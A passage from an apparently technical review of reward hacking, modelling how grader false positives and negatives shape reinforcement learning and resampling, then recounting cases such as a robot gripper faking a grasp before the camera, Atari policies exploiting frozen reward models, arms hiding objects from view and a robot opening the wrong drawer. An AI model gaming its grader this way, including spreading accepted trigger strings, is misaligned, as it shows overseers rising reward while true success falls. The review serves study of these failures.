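The rate also depends on which kind of error the grader makes. Suppose two graders each have a J of 0.3, and the policy is right 10% of the time. One grader accepts 30% of correct answers and no wrong ones, so σ is 0.17 and the advantage gap is 1.76. The other accepts all correct answers and 70% of wrong ones, so σ is 0.44 and the gap is only 0.68. False positives therefore slow learning more than false negatives do while the policy is weak. Near the end of training, false negatives slow it more. The remaining share of wrong answers eventually shrinks in proportion to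 1/t², where t is training time, if the grader has no false negatives, but only in proportion to 1/t if it has some.

Rad and colleagues estimate that training with a grader with J = 0.5 takes about twice as many steps as training with a perfect one when half the answers are correct and the two kinds of error are equally common. Once 99% of answers are correct, training with the same grader is about nine times slower than with a perfect one. Random errors can therefore lower the final accuracy of a run of fixed length, even if they would make no difference in an endless run.

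### The penalty for leaving the starting policy

In the model, a KL penalty for drifting from a reference policy adds a second term to the rate of change of p:

−β × p(1 − p) × [log-odds of p − log-odds of p₀]

Here β is the strength of the penalty, p₀ is the reference policy's share of correct answers, and the log-odds of p are ln(p/(1 − p)). The penalty pulls p back towards p₀, and the pull gets stronger as p moves further away. Rad and colleagues prove that p settles at a single point where the two terms cancel, which is above p₀ if J is positive and below it if J is negative.

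The table shows where a policy settles if half of the reference policy's answers are correct and β is a tenth of the learning rate. The values are calculated from the two-outcome formula, not measured in experiments.

| Grader | J | Final share correct |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1 | 93% |
| Accepts 75% of correct and 25% of wrong answers | 0.5 | 82% |
| Ignores correctness | 0 | 50% |
| Accepts 25% of correct and 75% of wrong answers | −0.5 | 18% |

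The penalty prevents total collapse under a misleading grader. With the penalty, random errors affect where the policy ends up as well as how fast it learns, because they weaken the reward signal and a weaker signal cannot move the policy as far from its reference.

Both terms contain the factor p(1 − p), so a policy that starts with no correct answers never acquires any, because the algorithm reinforces only what it samples. The same holds for a trigger, such as a string that makes a grader accept any answer containing it. If the policy never writes the string, the fault does no harm. Language models give almost every text some tiny probability, so in practice the limit is whether the behaviour appears during the run. The averaged equations do not capture this limit, because they let any share above zero grow, however small.

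### Unequal acceptance among wrong answers

All of these results assume that the grader accepts every wrong answer at the same rate. With an exploitable false positive, it accepts most wrong answers rarely and those with the trigger nearly always. A simple way to study this is the replicator equation from evolutionary biology, in which a type's share grows in proportion to its fitness minus the population's average fitness. For a behaviour with share x and acceptance rate a, when the grader accepts a share q of all answers:

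rate of change of x = x × (a − q)

The solution is that each behaviour's share at time t is proportional to

starting share × exp(a × t)

and dividing by the total over all behaviours makes the shares add up to 1.

Suppose a policy starts with three behaviours, using invented numbers. Correct answers make up 30% of its outputs, and the grader accepts 90% of them. Ordinary wrong answers make up 69.9%, and the grader accepts 2% of them. Wrong answers with a trigger make up the remaining 0.1%, and the grader accepts all of them.

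| Time t | Correct | Ordinary wrong | Trigger | J | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0% | 69.9% | 0.1% | 0.88 | 28.5% |
| 5 | 96.7% | 2.8% | 0.5% | 0.72 | 87.6% |
| 8.9 | 99.1% | 0.1% | 0.8% | 0.00 | 90.0% |
| 20 | 97.6% | under 0.1% | 2.4% | −0.10 | 90.2% |
| 40 | 84.6% | under 0.1% | 15.4% | −0.10 | 91.5% |
| 57 | 50.1% | under 0.1% | 49.9% | −0.10 | 95.0% |
| 80 | 9.1% | under 0.1% | 90.9% | −0.10 | 99.1% |

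J starts at about 0.88, which would guarantee success if errors were random, and accuracy does rise at first, to 99.1%. But the trigger spreads faster than correct answers and overtakes them at about t = 57. The share accepted rises throughout. Between t = 8.9 and t = 57, it climbs from 90% to 95% while accuracy falls by half. An engineer who saw only the proxy reward would think the policy had improved slightly.

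The rule about the sign of J still holds at each moment, because accuracy in this model changes at the rate p(1 − p) × J. But J falls during training. Training removes the ordinary wrong answers, so a growing share of the remaining wrong answers have the trigger, and the false-positive rate rises. J reaches 0 at t = 8.9, exactly when accuracy peaks. A measurement of J before training reflects the initial mixture of wrong answers, which training soon changes.

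The time at which the trigger overtakes correct answers is

ln(starting share of correct ÷ starting share of trigger) ÷ (acceptance rate of trigger − acceptance rate of correct)

which is ln(300)/0.10, or about 57. Rarity enters only through a logarithm. A trigger a thousand times rarer, at one answer in a million, would still take over at about t = 126, provided that the policy ever sampled it. The difference in acceptance rates has a much larger effect, and if it is zero there is no takeover. If the grader also accepted every correct answer, the ratio of correct answers to trigger answers would stay at 300 to 1 and accuracy would approach 99.7%. If it accepted the trigger less often than correct answers, the trigger would fade. Egashira and colleagues found that a policy did not learn to exploit a trigger that the grader accepted only half the time.

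In this example, the trigger takes over because the grader rejects a tenth of correct answers, so the result depends on false negatives as well as false positives.

#### Tasks the policy rarely solves

If only 0.3% of the policy's answers are correct at the start and the trigger still starts at 0.1%, the trigger overtakes correct answers at about t = 11 instead of 57, and accuracy never gets above about 52%. If the trigger starts out more common than correct answers, it stays more common throughout.

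Even this may be too optimistic, because a policy that tries to solve a new problem will sometimes fail. Suppose its only options are honest attempts, which succeed 30% of the time, and the trigger. The grader accepts honest attempts at a rate of 0.3 × 0.90 + 0.7 × 0.02, or 0.284. The trigger starts at one answer in a thousand and overtakes honest attempts at about t = 10. If honest attempts succeed 90% of the time, their acceptance rate is 0.812 and the trigger overtakes them at about t = 37.

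In this version, accepting every correct answer is not enough to prevent a takeover. When 30% of honest attempts succeed, it raises their acceptance rate only to 0.314, far below the trigger's 1.00. This is probably why Egashira and colleagues saw training collapse under graders that accepted all correct answers. A real policy lies between the two versions, because its success rate at honest attempts rises as it learns.

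#### How far to trust the illustration

The times in the table are not training steps. Dividing by σ, as GRPO does, changes how fast the policy moves along its path but not the path itself. How the policy's parameters represent its behaviours makes a larger difference. Rad and colleagues obtain the plain replicator equation for updates that limit the KL divergence from the previous policy. In their model of GRPO without that limit, each behaviour has its own parameter, which changes only when the policy samples that behaviour, so rare behaviours grow much more slowly.

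Suppose only correct answers and the trigger remain, with the trigger's share equal to x. In the plain equation, the logarithm of the ratio of the trigger's share to the correct answers' share grows by 0.1 per unit of time, whatever x is. In the GRPO version, before dividing by σ, it grows by 0.2 × x(1 − x), which is about 500 times slower when x is 0.001. Neither version accounts for a language model's shared parameters, which speed up the spread of a stock phrase. The illustration reliably shows which behaviour gains on which, but not how long this takes.

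A KL penalty has much the same effect as stopping training early. The policy that best balances acceptance against a penalty of strength β has the shares given by the formula above, with 1/β in place of t. A β of 0.11 corresponds to t = 8.9 and gives the peak accuracy of 99.1%. Accuracy is 51% at β = 1, where the penalty is too strong, and about 1% at β = 0.01, where it is too weak. Finding the best β requires knowing the true reward.

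The illustration also assumes that the grader's false negatives are random. If they are systematic, the policy can move to correct answers that always pass, and the trigger has no advantage over them. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove in *ROC-n-reroll* that if the grader's verdict on each answer is fixed, then as the KL penalty shrinks to zero, the best policy approaches the starting policy restricted to the answers that the grader accepts. The accuracy of this restricted policy is the grader's precision on the starting policy. In the example, that precision is 94.7% if the 2% of ordinary wrong answers that pass are also the same ones every time.

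### The ceiling on resampling

Engineers can produce the same restricted set of answers without any training. They sample answers from a fixed policy until the grader accepts one, and use that one. This is called resampling or rejection sampling. Its accuracy is the precision of the grader:

accuracy = p × TPR ÷ (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

Suppose a policy answers a hard question correctly 1% of the time, and a grader accepts every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones. On average, 0.01/(0.01 + 0.0495), or 17%, of accepted answers are correct, however many samples the engineers draw. The grader accepts its first answer after about 17 samples on average, and that answer is usually wrong. For 90% of accepted answers to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.1%.

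Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the exact result for a limited number of samples N. The system picks at random among the accepted answers, and fails if there are none:

accuracy = precision × [1 − (1 − q)^N]

For the same question and grader, this gives:

| Samples | Chance that at least one is correct | Chance that the chosen answer is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 8% |
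| 50 | 39% | 16% |
| 100 | 63% | 17% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 17% |

With a thousand samples, the correct answer is almost certainly among them, but the grader cannot tell it from about fifty accepted wrong ones.

The ceiling applies to both random and systematic errors, because the grader checks each answer only once. Their effects differ over repeated rounds. Suppose the engineers retrain the policy to imitate its accepted answers and then repeat the process. With random errors, each round multiplies the odds of a correct answer by TPR/FPR, which is 20 here. The odds go from 1:99 to 20:99, then 400:99, then 8,000:99, so accuracy rises from 1% to 17%, 80% and 99%. If the grader always accepts the same wrong answers, accuracy still rises to 17% in the first round, but every answer the policy then produces passes, so further rounds don't improve it. Random errors can therefore cap a single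 round of selection without changing the end point of training.

Checking the same answer several times has a similar effect. If the errors are independent, requiring a majority of three checks cuts the false-positive rate from 5% to 0.7% and raises the ceiling from 17% to 58%. Iyengar notes that more checks change nothing if the grader always repeats its verdict, and proves that a majority vote lowers the ceiling when it raises the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of correct ones. Suppose half of all answers are correct and each check passes them 90% of the time. Among wrong answers, a fifth pass each check 60% of the time and the others never pass. One check gives a precision of 88%. A majority vote over very many checks accepts every correct answer but also all of that fifth of the wrong answers, so precision falls to 83%. Iyengar found that language models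 acting as judges met the condition for a lower ceiling on MATH-500 mathematics problems but not on GPQA science questions.

#### Weaker models and harder tasks

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured the ceiling on programming problems. At the time, some researchers hoped that a weak model could match a strong one by trying many times. The study used the original unit tests of two benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, as the grader, and treated a solution as correct if it also passed much larger test suites. It drew at least 200 samples per HumanEval task and 50 per MBPP task. Weaker models had a larger share of wrong solutions among those that passed the original tests. Even with unlimited samples, several models could not have matched the accuracy of a single attempt by GPT-4o, then a leading model. Much of the effect came from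 tasks with poor tests. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval tasks, fewer than 90% of passing solutions were correct.

The formula predicts lower precision for weaker models even if the false-positive rate is the same for all models, because a smaller p means more wrong answers that the tests could accept. However, Iyengar found on three programming benchmarks that tests accept a larger share of wrong solutions when those solutions come from stronger models. A stronger model can still have higher precision despite its higher false-positive rate. Suppose a weak model is right 20% of the time and the tests accept 5% of its wrong solutions, while a strong model is right 80% of the time and the tests accept 10% of its wrong solutions. If every correct solution passes, precision is 83% for the weak model and 98% for the strong one.

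Resampling also concentrates attempts on the tasks where a pass from the grader is least reliable. Stroebl and colleagues model this with easy and hard tasks, using values they observed for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. Easy tasks make up 58% of the total, and Llama solves them in 87% of attempts, compared with 13% for hard tasks. The tests accept every correct solution and 25% of wrong ones. If the first attempt passes, it is correct 84% of the time. If it fails, the task is probably hard, so a second attempt that passes is correct only 58% of the time, and a third only 42%. If a wrong solution does as much harm as a correct one does good, it is best to stop after two attempts, even if computation is free. If it does twice as much harm, one attempt is best.

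In Stroebl and colleagues' experiments with real samples, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models shown when the harm from a wrong solution was set at four times the benefit of a correct one. However, the share of wrong solutions rose much faster with repeated attempts for some models than for others, and the researchers could not explain why.

### Scores, thresholds and the ROC curve

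When a grader returns a score, raising the acceptance threshold lowers FPR but usually lowers TPR too. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots this trade-off, with FPR on the horizontal axis and TPR on the vertical. A grader that ignores quality lies on the diagonal, and J is a point's height above the diagonal.

If computation is cheap, an engineer can set a very high threshold and keep sampling until something passes. Dorner and colleagues show that the accuracy of this strategy depends on the curve near its bottom-left corner, where the grader accepts almost nothing. If the curve starts at zero with slope m, then as the threshold rises the accuracy approaches

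m × p ÷ (m × p + 1 − p)

The slope compares how often correct and wrong answers get the very highest scores. For a question that the policy answers correctly 1% of the time, a slope of 20 gives an accuracy limit of 17%, and a slope of 2,000 gives 95%. If some correct answers score higher than every wrong one, accuracy can reach 100%.

Two graders with the same J (true positive rate minus false positive rate) can produce very different accuracy when a policy resamples until an answer is accepted. Suppose the policy answers a question correctly 1% of the time. A grader that accepts 30% of correct answers and no wrong ones has a J of 0.3 and gives perfect accuracy. If the grader instead accepts every correct answer and 70% of wrong ones, J is still 0.3, but accuracy is only 1.4%.

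If wrong answers containing a trigger earn the highest score of all, the ROC curve is flat at the start. The strictest thresholds then accept only those answers, and accuracy falls to zero. The same happens at large N in best-of-N sampling, in which the system draws N answers and returns the one with the highest score. If one answer in a thousand contains the trigger, the system returns such an answer 1% of the time when N is 10, 63% of the time when N is 1,000, and almost always when N is 5,000. Dorner and colleagues prove that, for answers that are simply right or wrong, a larger N can reduce accuracy only if the ROC curve is not concave, meaning that its slope increases somewhere as FPR rises. The slope increases in this way when the curve climbs after a flat start.

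They also prove that the two methods have the same limit, although when the curve is concave, rejection sampling is at least as accurate for the same average number of samples. Since training approaches rejection sampling as the KL penalty vanishes, they suggest that the same limit may apply to trained policies. That inference applies to one question at a time, with a fixed grader and a policy that can redistribute probability freely over answers.

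Accuracy at low sample counts is weak evidence of the limit, because light selection depends mainly on the top-right part of the curve, where the grader accepts nearly everything. For almost any record of accuracy up to a given number of samples, Dorner and colleagues can construct two graders that fit it, one with which accuracy eventually falls to 0% and one with which it eventually reaches 100%. They saw a milder version of this on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K. A small model's answers were equally accurate at low sample counts whether a 4-billion-parameter or a 32-billion-parameter model graded them, but a clear gap appeared as the number of samples grew. Knowing that the curve is concave rules out a fall in accuracy but does not show whether accuracy has already reached its limit or would eventually reach 100%.

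## Case reports and experiments in games, simulation and robotics

The boat race had a fixed scoring formula, but nobody can write one for most of what people want robots to do. Researchers have instead trained reward functions on human judgements, photographs and video. They rarely know in advance which behaviours a learned reward function will wrongly accept, or how often a policy will produce them. The earliest evidence comes from individual cases.

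### A hand in front of the camera

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained policies for Atari games and simulated robots without giving them the usual scores. A person watched two clips of the policy's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and chose the better one. The researchers fitted a neural network, called a reward model, to these choices. If R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards it predicts for the two clips, then

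probability that the person prefers clip 1 = exp(R₁) ÷ (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

so a difference of 1 between the totals corresponds to a 73% chance of preferring the higher-scoring clip. The policy trained on the predicted rewards while the person went on comparing new clips. Either the person or the network could therefore cause a false positive.

In the best-known case, human evaluators mistook bad behaviour for good. OpenAI's post *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but learned to hold its empty gripper between the camera and the object. The evaluators saw a flat video, in which this can look much like a grasp. Training probably reached this behaviour gradually. Evaluators would tend to prefer clips in which the gripper overlapped the object on screen, so the reward model would learn to score overlap highly, and hovering in front of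 an object is easier than holding it. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene to help the evaluators judge depth. More comparisons of the original video would probably not have helped, because the evaluators would have kept making the same mistake.

In a Pong experiment, Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons for training the reward model at the start of training. Some policies learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events. The comparisons were correct, because a program made them from the game's real score. But they covered only early play, and the reward model captured only part of the true reward.

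### Frozen reward models in Atari

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) extended the method to nine games and started the policies from human demonstrations. The reward model received four consecutive greyscale frames of 84 by 84 pixels, with the score blacked out. It learned from up to 6,800 comparisons, which covered less than 1% of the policy's 50 million steps of play. In most runs, a program again made the comparisons using the game score.

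The researchers then took the reward model from the most successful run of each game, froze it, and trained a new policy on it from scratch. The new policies did not do significantly better than the originals in any game, although a fully trained reward model ought to make a game easier to learn. They did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In the runs that Ibarz and colleagues plotted for these three games, the predicted reward rose while the game score fell sharply.

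They attribute the exploits partly to timing. The reward models generally matched the true score closely across 1,000 steps of play but less closely across 25, and in some games a policy could exploit a slightly mistimed reward. For example, a model might give a reward just before a character picks up a key. In ordinary play the character then picks up the key, so the error hardly matters. But a policy trained on the model could collect the reward repeatedly by approaching the key and backing away.

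In the original runs, labelling continued throughout training. Once the policy used an exploit often, it appeared in the clips being compared. Those clips lost their comparisons, and the exploit stopped earning reward. The score sometimes dropped for a while as the predicted reward rose, but the researchers found persistent reward hacking only when the reward model was frozen.

Continued labelling works only if the labels are right. When human contractors compared clips of Pong and Breakout, they prioritised hitting the ball over scoring points, so the policy could sometimes gain reward by dropping the ball to get an easy hit after the restart. In other games they favoured clips in which the policy seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. The resulting rewards trapped the policy in repetitive, fruitless behaviour.

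These cases show that training can reach false positives that nobody planted, but not how often this happens. Researchers are more likely to report a robot that fakes a grasp than a flawed reward model that caused no trouble. The Atari result, three games out of nine, is also a poor estimate of the rate, because those three were the ones Ibarz and colleagues had added to the usual set for being hard to explore.

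### Success classifiers as rewards

A laboratory robot has no game score to serve as a reward, but a finished task is easy to photograph. An engineer can train a classifier to tell pictures of successes from pictures of failures and use its output as the reward. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2019) uses the logarithm of the predicted probability of success, so a probability of 0.9 gives a reward of about −0.1 and a probability of 0.01 gives about −4.6. The logarithm often rises smoothly as the robot approaches its goal, which helps the policy learn.

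Photographs of success are easy to supply because there are few ways for a mug to stand on a coaster, but far more scenes count as failure. An 84 by 84 pixel colour image from the robot's camera consists of 21,168 numbers, and no collection of photographs covers more than a tiny part of what the camera might show. The classifier still returns a probability for images unlike those in the collection, but no training example has corrected it there, and some of these probabilities will be high by accident. Testing the classifier on held-out photographs from the same collection won't reveal the problem, because they show the same kinds of scene.

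Training the policy exposes the classifier's false positives, because it moves the robot towards whatever the classifier scores highest, including scenes unlike any in the photographs. According to Singh and colleagues, only a set of failure examples covering every possible state would rule out such exploitation in advance.

Collecting failures from the states the policy visits is more practical. *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (2018) introduced VICE, which keeps retraining the classifier using the current policy's behaviour as examples of failure. On every task in the comparison, VICE outperformed a classifier trained once in advance.

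Singh and colleagues had a person check some of the classifier's judgements. At fixed intervals, the robot displays the image that the classifier has rated most likely to be a success since the last check, and the person's yes or no becomes a new training example. They also tried the more common method of asking about the images on which the classifier was least certain, but it did not work very well. That method improves accuracy across all images, whereas false positives occur only among the images that the classifier rates as successes.

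The methods were tested on a real robot arm, with 80 pictures of success per task and 25 to 75 questions per run. The table gives success rates over 10 trials.

| Task | Classifier trained in advance | Policy's behaviour as failures (VICE) | Questions only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| Drape a cloth over a box | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Put a book on a shelf | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |

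The zeros in the first column may not all be due to false positives. In simulated versions of two other tasks, opening a door and picking up a ball, training with a reward that was always correct but gave no credit for partial progress also failed in most runs. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from smoother rewards rather than fewer false positives.

### Treating the policy's attempts as unlabelled

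Using all of the policy's behaviour as examples of failure avoids false positives, but it causes false negatives once the policy starts to succeed. The classifier must then learn to reject successes, and can do so only through irrelevant details such as the lighting.

Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, treat the policy's attempts as an unlabelled mixture of successes and failures. Let η be the share of successes in the mixture, and let the loss on a set of images measure how far the classifier is from rejecting them all. Then:

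loss on mixture = η × loss on successes + (1 − η) × loss on failures

Nobody has labelled the failures, but demonstrations by an expert provide examples of success. Rearranging gives the missing term:

(1 − η) × loss on failures = loss on mixture − η × loss on successes

Suppose 30% of attempts succeed, and the loss for accepting attempts is 0.8 on the mixture and 2.0 on the demonstrations. The loss on the demonstrations is high because the classifier rightly accepts them. The failures then contribute 0.8 − 0.3 × 2.0 = 0.2, because the subtraction removes the penalty for accepting the successes in the mixture. A large neural network can drive this estimate below zero by memorising the demonstrations, so Xu and Denil stop it from falling much further.

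They used the same method to protect a reward model trained on scored examples. A second network learns which states resemble the scored ones, and the reward is set to zero everywhere else. The scored examples came from every stage of another policy's training, from random movement to mastery, yet the unprotected reward model still had exploitable errors in all three of their simulated tasks:

- A two-legged walker held a walking pose without moving.
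- An arm that was supposed to lift an object dropped it while the gripper was out of the camera's view, and went on receiving a high reward.
- An arm that was supposed to stack cubes hid all the objects from the camera.

With the protection, policies learned to lift about as well as policies trained on the true reward, and they also learned to stack. Taking the lowest score from several reward models, a common precaution, failed for the walker. Its performance improved at first and then declined because none of the models was reliable in the states it reached. Treating all of the policy's states as unreliable also failed in both arm tasks.

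The classifier rejects nearly everything when η is too low and accepts nearly everything when it is too high. Xu and Denil found that 0.5 worked best in their lifting task, and *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (2020) also uses 0.5 throughout, although the true share rises as a policy improves. The protection also depends on exploits looking unfamiliar, because a false positive that resembles the scored examples would keep its reward.

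### Questions about behaviour that has not happened

In the methods described so far, a policy has to reach a false positive before anyone can label it, which is unacceptable if the behaviour is dangerous. Reddy and colleagues developed ReQueST, in which the user labels hypothetical behaviour instead. An optimiser composes short sequences of behaviour using a model of the environment that predicts what each action will do, and the user labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe. A group of neural networks learns to predict the labels, and the reward is the average value of the three classes, weighted by their predicted probabilities. In the navigation task described below, good is worth 1, neutral 0 and unsafe −10, so a step with a 60% chance of being good and a 10% chance of being unsafe has a reward of −0.4.

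The optimiser composes four kinds of query.

| What the query maximises | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Disagreement among the networks | Obtain labels that are likely to change the reward model |
| Predicted reward | Expose false positives |
| Predicted penalty | Collect examples of unsafe behaviour, which are rare in ordinary data |
| Distance from behaviour already labelled | Cover a wide range of behaviour |

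Another setting controls how realistic the queries must be. Unrealistic queries can be more informative, but a person may not be able to interpret them.

In the navigation task, a point moves around a square that contains a goal region and a trap. It starts in the lower left corner during training and in the upper right corner during testing, where the trap lies between it and the goal. The first labels came from a few demonstrations in which the point moved up and to the right to reach the goal. The reward model extrapolated from these that going further up and to the right was also good. The first queries that maximised predicted reward were therefore in the upper right corner, well past the goal. The user labelled them neutral, and later reward-maximising queries moved into the goal region.

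By the end, the reward model classified all the unsafe states as unsafe, and the policy never entered the trap. Reddy and colleagues compared this with two baselines that used feedback only on behaviour a policy had carried out in the training environment. The baselines' reward models identified none of the unsafe states, and their policies had a failure rate of 75%.

The users in all these experiments were programs that applied the true reward, so they could not make a mistake like the one in the grasping case or be confused by a query. The design of the navigation task also favoured ReQueST, because the baselines rarely came near the trap in training, while ReQueST could query any point in the square. When training and testing started from the same place, the baselines did as well as ReQueST or better.

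The results also give weak support for the queries aimed at false positives. Leaving them out did not worsen the navigation results, but leaving out the queries about disagreement did. In a car-racing game, the queries about penalties mattered most. The experiments therefore support asking about places the policy has not visited, but not searching specifically for high predicted reward.

### Rewards from vision-language models

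Training a new reward model for every task is slow, so many researchers now use vision-language models, which learn from images or video paired with text. Some of these models convert a video or a sentence into a list of numbers called a vector. The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point in the same direction and lower otherwise. The reward is based on the similarity between the vector for a video of the policy's recent behaviour and the vector for an instruction such as "climb the ladder".

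*The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested two reward functions of this type in a grid-navigation task, a two-dimensional survival game and Montezuma's Revenge. In all three, policies trained with the extra rewards scored lower than policies trained without them, though only slightly lower in Montezuma's Revenge.

The similarity scores reflected shared words and images more than whether the policy had followed the instruction. "Take the red pill" and "take the blue pill", for example, may have similar vectors but require different actions. The scores also stayed high when the researchers reversed a video, negated its instruction, or showed only the first half of a two-part task. In Montezuma's Revenge, the policy had to fetch a key and leave the room, but it received rewards across large areas of the screen, even for falling off cliffs.

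Huang and colleagues compared false negatives with false positives, starting from a correct reward for each subgoal. One version introduced false negatives by removing the reward from a percentage of the rewarding states. Another kept all the correct rewards but introduced false positives by adding a small one-off reward of 0.1 at the same percentage of locations on the map. The false positives did more damage. In tasks like these, a policy that has not yet reached any subgoal receives no correct rewards, so it may have only false ones to learn from. The mathematical model of random errors likewise predicts that false positives slow a weak policy more than false negatives do.

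However, the two percentages are not equivalent, because a map has far more locations than rewarding states. The researchers also prove that false positives, but not false negatives, can raise an upper limit on the policy's loss, though a higher limit does not necessarily mean a higher loss. They acknowledge that their tasks, in which true rewards are extremely rare, may exaggerate the harm from false positives, and that rewarding partly correct behaviour can sometimes help a policy explore.

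Their remedy, BiMI, gives a reward only once, and only if the similarity exceeds a high threshold. It also reduces the reward for any instruction that the grader seems to mark as fulfilled too often. Scores rose by an average of 67% with one reward function and 22% with the other. Most of the gain came from the grid task, and scores in the survival game fell by 15% and 12%.

### Success detectors and video reward models in 2026

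Newer graders estimate from video whether a robot has completed its task. Developers often report a grader's accuracy as an AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, where chance is 0.5. In *TOPReward* (2026), a general-purpose vision-language model reached 0.965 on 150 successful and 129 failed attempts, and a version of Robometer, a reward model built for robots, reached 0.930.

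Individual mistakes can still be obvious. *RoboReward* (2026) describes how Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, Google's robotics model, gave 5 out of 5 to an attempt that ended with the robot holding a toy monkey above a towel instead of placing it on the towel. It gave 2 out of 5 to an attempt in which the robot successfully opened a drawer. Training on labelled failures does not reliably help. *FailBench* (2026) tested detectors on 2,197 attempts from 14 sources, and those trained to detect robot failures scored below every general-purpose model except the smallest. All five that could be compared directly with their base models did worse than those models.

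*SOLE-R1* (2026) compares the success that a grader perceives during training with true success, because a fixed set of videos cannot reveal what happens when a policy trains on the grader's scores. When general-purpose models such as GPT-5 and Gemini supplied the reward, failed runs mostly had high perceived success and low true success, which indicates reward hacking. Failures with SOLE-R1, a model trained to supply rewards, more often occurred because its rewards were too flat or noisy for the policy to learn from. All the models sometimes missed brief events, misjudged objects partly out of view, or gave credit because an object was near its target.

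#### Two drawers

In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied a false positive that the usual checks do not catch. They trained a robot policy in simulation to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. Robometer estimated the probability of success from eight frames of each attempt. In a control condition, the simulator reported whether the policy had completed the task. The table gives percentage-point changes from initial rates of 17.2% for successes and 14.1% for failures in which the robot opened the upper drawer instead.

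| Reward | Change in successes | Change in wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator's report | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B, another reward model | +5.9 | +11.6 |

An engineer who monitored only the success rate would have seen it improve under all three rewards. Testing Robometer beforehand would not have raised much concern either, because its AUC on the starting policy's attempts was 0.85. That figure averages over two kinds of failure. In most failures the robot made little progress, and Robometer separated these from successes well, with a calculated AUC of about 0.91. Its AUC for separating wrong-drawer failures from successes was only 0.54, barely better than chance.

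Luo and colleagues explain the result with the formula given earlier for the best policy under a KL penalty, using each outcome's average score in place of an acceptance rate. An outcome's share grows if it scores higher than the outcomes it can replace. The next table applies the formula to the real starting shares, but with invented scores of 0.6 for a success, 0.5 for the wrong drawer and 0.1 for other failures. In the table, strength is 1 divided by the weight of the penalty.

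| Strength of training | Success | Wrong drawer | Other failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | 14% | 69% |
| 2 | 32% | 21% | 47% |
| 5 | 55% | 27% | 18% |
| 20 | 90% | 10% | under 1% |

Wrong-drawer failures nearly double before they decline, even though successes always score higher. At first, successes and wrong-drawer failures both replace low-scoring failures. Successes start to replace wrong-drawer failures only when the low-scoring failures have nearly gone. The experiments showed the early part of this pattern. In five runs from a different starting policy, 302 attempts that had failed in other ways became successes, and 189 became wrong-drawer failures.

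The rule requires only attempts by the starting policy, so the researchers could make predictions before training. In a second task, a robot had to stack a red cube on a block while a decoy cube sat nearby. The policy chose a cube by its position, so stacking the decoy more often meant stacking the target less often. The rule predicted that decoy stacking would increase only where it scored higher than stacking the target, which was the case in one of three arrangements. Training raised decoy stacks from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and eliminated them in the other two.

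Luo and colleagues also ran the drawer policies on a real robot, with 120 trials per condition. The robot opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of trials before training, 24.2% after training with Robometer, and 10.0% after training with the simulator's report. The size of the gap between the two trained conditions is uncertain, with a 95% interval of roughly 4 to 25 percentage points.

To remove the false reward, they re-rendered each simulated attempt with every object the instruction did not mention back in its original place, and had Robometer score the new frames. Opening the upper drawer then earned nothing, because the drawer appeared not to have moved. Successes rose by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9. The repair needs no labels, but it requires a way to re-render the scene and targets only rewards earned by moving the wrong object.

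## Experiments that insert known errors into the grader

The drawer experiment could separate real successes from false ones because the simulator recorded what the robot had done. Researchers who train language models can do the same on tasks such as arithmetic, where a program can compute the right answer. They start with a correct grader, add an error of their choice, and train a policy on the resulting scores. The original grader still records the true reward, but the policy never receives it. Only the error differs between runs, so they can attribute large differences in the outcome to it.

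### Random errors

The simplest way to corrupt the grader is to reverse a share e of its verdicts at random. The grader then accepts a share 1 − e of correct answers and e of wrong ones, so J is 1 − 2e. J falls to 0.2 when 40% of verdicts are reversed and to 0 when half are.

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, reversed 40% of the rewards while training Qwen-2.5-7B on mathematics. The model's accuracy still rose from 5% to 72%, compared with 75% under correct rewards. Gupta and Joshi add that the rewards were reversed for whole questions instead of single answers, that the model learned nothing when half were reversed, and that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed. The failure at 50% is expected because J is 0 at that rate. At 30%, J is still 0.4, which should have slowed Llama's learning but not made it collapse.

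In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP, a set of short Python problems. For each question, their grader had a chosen probability of reversing the test results of all 16 answers together. The table gives the best validation score, averaged over four to six runs.

| Groups reversed | Best score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.900 |
| 10% | 0.894 |
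| 20% | 0.896 |
| 30% | 0.880 |
| 40% | 0.817 |
| 50% | 0.599 |

At error rates up to 20%, the losses were too small to distinguish from chance, but the validation set had only 90 problems and the confidence intervals allow for losses of two or three points. The reward still carried some signal at a 50% error rate because the grader kept a fixed penalty for answers without code, so the policy could still learn to include code.

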